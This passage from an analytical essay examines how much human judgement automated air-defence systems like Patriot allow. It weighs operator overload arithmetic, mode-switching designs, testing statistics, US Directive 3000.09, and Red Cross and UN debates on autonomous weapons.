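Group approval is only as reliable as the grouping. If each track in a volley has a 1% chance of being something else, a group of 12 contains at least one mistake about 11% of the time, and a group of 50 about 40% of the time. The operator is unlikely to notice the mistake because he is judging the pattern rather than each track. Group approval therefore suits missiles that arrive from one direction on similar paths, but is poorly suited to a mixture of drones, decoys and returning aircraft.

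Under the American directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects "specific target groups", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. Selecting a general class or type of target does not count. An operator who approves the 12 tracks now on the screen has therefore selected his targets. If he approves all ballistic missiles for the next ten minutes, he has in effect switched on automatic mode. New tracks should not join an approved group, though in a long raid this means the operator must approve group after group.

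Under this definition, the Department of Defense would class a system as semi-autonomous even if one press of a switch could launch 24 interceptors, so the label is little indication of how carefully anyone checked the targets.

### A mode that switches under load

A system could also stay in semi-automatic mode on quiet days and switch to automatic when the crew can no longer keep up. The natural trigger follows from the overload arithmetic:

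switch when tracks × decision time > consoles × window

With one console, a 60-second window and 15 seconds per decision, the system would switch to automatic mode at the fifth track. The rule reduces leakers in heavy raids, but it keeps the crew's protection of friendly aircraft only in raids light enough for the crew to decide on every track. In the 20-track raid it gives the same result as automatic mode, including the 3.2 friendly aircraft hit.

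Interference that creates false tracks can also set off the trigger, switching the system to automatic mode when its radar picture is least reliable. An enemy could do the same with cheap decoys, perhaps timed to arrive as friendly aircraft return.

A more familiar danger is mode confusion, in which an operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another. In 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the pilots had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode where the same digits meant 3,300 feet a minute. The order to ready Patriot's launchers in 2003 was the same kind of mistake, even though a person had chosen the mode. Such mistakes are more likely when a system changes mode by itself.

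Designers can reduce the risk by setting different thresholds for entering and leaving automatic mode. The system could go to automatic at five tracks and return only when the count falls below two and the operator confirms. With a single threshold, it would switch back and forth as the count moved between four and five. The directive also requires displays to show clearly what the operator must do and what the system will do. Under the directive, a change in how a system moves between operating states may require testing the whole system again, and adding a load trigger would be such a change.

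A simpler design has no trigger. The computer holds each track for the operator until the last moment at which a shot can succeed, and fires only if he has not reached that track. Patriot's operator override time, which holds each target for up to 30 seconds, is a limited version of this. An operator who has time to check four tracks would check every track in a raid of four, and the computer would handle the other 16 in a raid of 20. The weakness is that the computer fires when the operator does nothing, so an operator who is tired or looking elsewhere has in effect turned on automatic mode without knowing it.

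### Crews who question particular tracks

Crews can use their limited time better if they know which tracks to check first. In the example, if an operator in automatic mode checks the eight slower tracks before any ballistic missile, the operator vetoes two wrong shots on average instead of 0.8. The battery then hits an average of two friendly aircraft instead of 3.2, and no extra missiles get through.

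Useful signs that a label may be wrong include a ballistic missile that no other sensor has reported, a supposed cruise missile that is climbing, and an unidentified track heading home along a usual return route. The Army's newer training in questioning labels should help, though Hawley found that instructors mostly added such exercises to older courses without making the courses much longer. The method fails when a wrong label looks ordinary, or when a unit bases its list of suspicious signs on its last accident and the next one is different.

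Hawley compares Patriot units with what Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines, which keep working safely in complex and unpredictable conditions. Their staff stay wary even when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. In 2017 he did not think Patriot units met this standard. He added that several of these organisations had to build subcultures at odds with their parent organisations, which may be hard in an army that moves soldiers to new jobs every few years.

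His three conditions for prudent use of automation follow from this:

- Users must accept that the system is fallible, and build up trust in it gradually and separately for each kind of situation.
- Crews need real expertise, which comes from long hands-on practice with "tough cases" and not from rehearsing procedures.
- Developers must be able to change the design after they see people use it.

The third condition concerns how the Pentagon buys weapons. Officials fix the requirements, engineers build the system, and most of the serious testing with crews comes just before the decision to field it. Hawley calls this an "irreversible waterfall" because by then nobody has the time or money to rethink a design that confuses its operators. Users improvise when a system lacks the control they want, as they did with Patriot's launcher standby.

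All three conditions are sensible, but none specifies how reliable the system or how expert the crew must be before a commander should use automatic mode. A unit could therefore believe in good faith that it meets them and still be wrong about its own system.

### What would justify trust in automatic mode

Since Patriot tended to make errors in testing when events departed from the script, tests of automatic mode should include raids that neither the crew nor the software's developers have seen, with friendly aircraft off course, false tracks, lost links and decoys. Testers should run the same raid in each mode and count both leakers and friendly aircraft hit, because counting only one would favour whichever mode the designers already preferred.

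Showing that an error is rare takes a very large sample. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* trials, the usual rule of thumb puts its true error rate below 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. To show that automatic mode is safer than it was in 2003, when Patriot hit one friendly flight in about 20,500, testers would need some 61,500 friendly flights without a wrong shot. Nobody will fly that many test sorties, but a battery could run its automatic mode with the launchers disconnected and record what it would have fired at. At 500 flights a day, this would take about four months. The result would be valid for ordinary traffic but much weaker evidence about a raid with jamming and debris, so simulation would have to cover that part.

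Armies should also break down the figures by target type. Suppose a system handles 900 ballistic missile tracks with one error and 100 low-flying tracks with ten. Its overall error rate is 1.1%, but its error rate for low-flying tracks is 10%. A commander who saw the separate rates might allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles but require human approval for low-flying targets. Armies have reason to keep exact figures secret, since an enemy could exploit a known weakness. They could still share them with allied air forces, whose crews bear much of the risk, and with independent testers.

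A record of vetoes would show whether the crew improves the outcome. Even a skilled crew can make it worse when friendly aircraft are rare among its targets. Suppose the computer proposes 2,000 right shots and 12 wrong ones in a year of simulated raids, and the crew vetoes 40 of the right shots and ten of the wrong ones. The crew's judgement is very good, since it stopped 83% of the wrong shots and only 2% of the right ones, although four vetoes in five were mistakes. If a leaker and a false engagement are equally harmful, then by the break-even rule the vetoes did more harm than good, because they let through 40 extra leakers and saved ten aircraft.

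Such records depend on somebody collecting data after a system enters service, as the directive requires. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and KJZZ does not say that any was an air defence system. But a unit whose system is not monitored will learn about the system's errors mainly from accidents.

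### What the American directive permits

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said in 2021 that policy required a human to authorise the engagement, and says he was wrong. A commander who made the same mistake might keep a battery in semi-automatic mode, thinking the directive required it.

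US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations with personnel, or on vehicles, ships or aircraft with people aboard, provided that they fire at equipment and not directly at people. Exempt weapons must still go through realistic testing and a legal review.

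The exemption fits ballistic missile defence well, because even a single missile leaves very little time. It fits automatic fire at a few slow drones less well, because a few drones that leave a crew 15 minutes to respond are neither a time-critical attack nor a saturation attack. It also offers aircrews less protection than the phrase about equipment might suggest, because an aircraft is presumably equipment even with a pilot inside.

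The Department of Defense's 2012 version had a similar exemption for "human-supervised" weapons that defended manned installations and platforms. The 2023 text extends this to networked defence by a weapon that is not at the installation it protects. That suits modern air defence, where a launcher may be some distance from the base, but the supervising operator may then depend entirely on what the network shows.

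The directive requires that operators be able to step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and that they have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These are mostly design requirements, and an operator facing 20 missiles could have a working switch but no time to decide when to use it. The directive also requires the services to certify that operators have had the right training, though Hawley's experience suggests that certification may not show how well prepared they are.

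The Pentagon's directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, not as "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The directive does not forbid commanders from withdrawing a battery's permission to fire, but anyone who justified doing so as the safest choice would be using a narrower idea of safety than the Pentagon's.

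Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 directive for keeping waivers of the senior review and leaving key terms ambiguous. The waivers apply in cases of urgent military need, when testing is also likely to be weakest. A defence of the policy in War on the Rocks pointed out that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, and argued that talk of a "loop" wrongly implies constant human oversight. On this view, the important judgement comes before the weapon is deployed. That is persuasive for the choice of zones and modes, but judgement made before deployment cannot account for a returning aircraft whose transponder has just failed.

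The policy may already have changed. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. If the Pentagon has finished the update, it does not seem to have published it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. It also argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to weapon as a weapon system, which makes sense for air defence because the launcher is often the least intelligent part.

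### The Red Cross and the United Nations

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states adopt binding international rules on autonomous weapons. It wants states to ban those whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which they are used. It also wants people to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

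An automatic battery that fires only at ballistic missiles, in a fixed area and during a raid, would meet most of these conditions. It would be harder to reconcile with the suggestion that armies use such weapons only where no civilians are present, because airliners usually fly in the airspace that a city's battery defends. A saturation attack also prevents the kind of supervision that lets a person act "in time". The Red Cross's limits on area and duration would still apply during such an attack, because commanders can set them beforehand.

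States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts was to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of governments and campaign groups want autonomous weapons regulated or banned on ethical grounds.

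Governments disagree about how much control a person must have. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the expert group in September 2025. Britain's defence ministry uses both that phrase and "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles refer to appropriate judgement and care. None of these phrases settles whether one approval for a whole raid is enough, or whether an operator who can veto four of 20 shots is in control of the other 16. A rule that set a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of tracks per operator would be much easier to check, but it would be much harder to negotiate, and armies might have to break it in the first heavy raid.

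### The argument over speed and testing

Many supporters of automation describe the person as the bottleneck. Companies that sell automated weapons have an obvious interest in this view, but others share it. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but it also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

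The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI technologies do not select or strike targets by themselves. Patriot in automatic mode and Phalanx do select and strike targets by themselves, so the statement can be true only if the department does not count them as AI, a distinction that makes no difference to the people in a targeted aircraft.

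Hawley, an air defence officer before he became a psychologist, represents the other side well because he accepts that defending against a saturation attack requires automation. He objects to trusting a system before anyone has learned where it fails. The two sides largely agree about the arithmetic of a saturation attack, but disagree about whether an army should find an automated system's mistakes before fielding it or learn from them afterwards.

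A memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 leans towards speed. In it, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also allows interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and stops the services from repeating a safety review unless a change creates new risk. In November, Hegseth issued a corrected copy of what appears to be the same memo (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

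The memo is right to count delay as a risk, as shown by Tower 22, which the Army had refused a system that could shoot down drones. But the memo speeds up the supply of weapons without changing the rules on firing them. An interim approval would be easier to defend if it came with the limits described above, such as allowing fire only at slow drones in a fixed area until the next test. Reusing another service's safety review is riskier, because a gun that is safe at a desert outpost may not be safe beside a busy helicopter base.

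### Where AI could help the operator

AI might help the operator decide faster while leaving the decision to him. The GAO's ten projects include tools that identify targets, process surveillance data and support tactical decisions, and the Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it would field AI tools for battle management. In a Patriot shelter, such a tool could sort the queue by which tracks the operator still has time to deal with, or flag the few whose behaviour does not match their label.

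If an aid cut the decision from 15 seconds to five, the operator in the example could check 12 of the 20 tracks instead of four. If he had to approve every shot, average leakers would fall from 12.8 to 6.4. In automatic mode with vetoes, the average number of friendly aircraft hit would fall from 3.2 to 1.6. This is the only change in this section that halves both errors, but the figures assume that the operator is still always right after five seconds. If he accepts the aid's output without checking it, the battery will have the same error rate as the aid.

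An aid that uses only the fire-control computer's data adds little, just as a second operator at the same screen would, and its agreement may make the operator more confident in a wrong label. A useful aid would need its own sources, such as flight plans, a camera or a neighbouring radar.

Tests of such aids have so far not closely matched a missile crew's problem. The simulation by Jones and colleagues assumed how fast automation would be and did not measure whether its advice was right. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, an algorithm produced about ten plans within seconds, while human planners took about a quarter of an hour to produce three, but a general involved in the work said that not all of the algorithm's plans were workable. The Air Force later reported better results from other software. The Air Force tests were planning exercises, where people have time to read and reject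 a bad plan, but an operator with a minute for 20 tracks does not have time to find and reject bad advice about one of them.

AI also makes it harder to show that an aid deserves trust. The directive requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram an AI weapon with new data, which is useful when the enemy changes tactics. But each update may alter the aid's errors, so 61,500 clean flights with last month's version are only partial evidence about this month's. Developers could replay the recorded flights through every new version before crews receive it. That would quickly reveal old mistakes that had come back, but not mistakes over targets that nobody has yet recorded.
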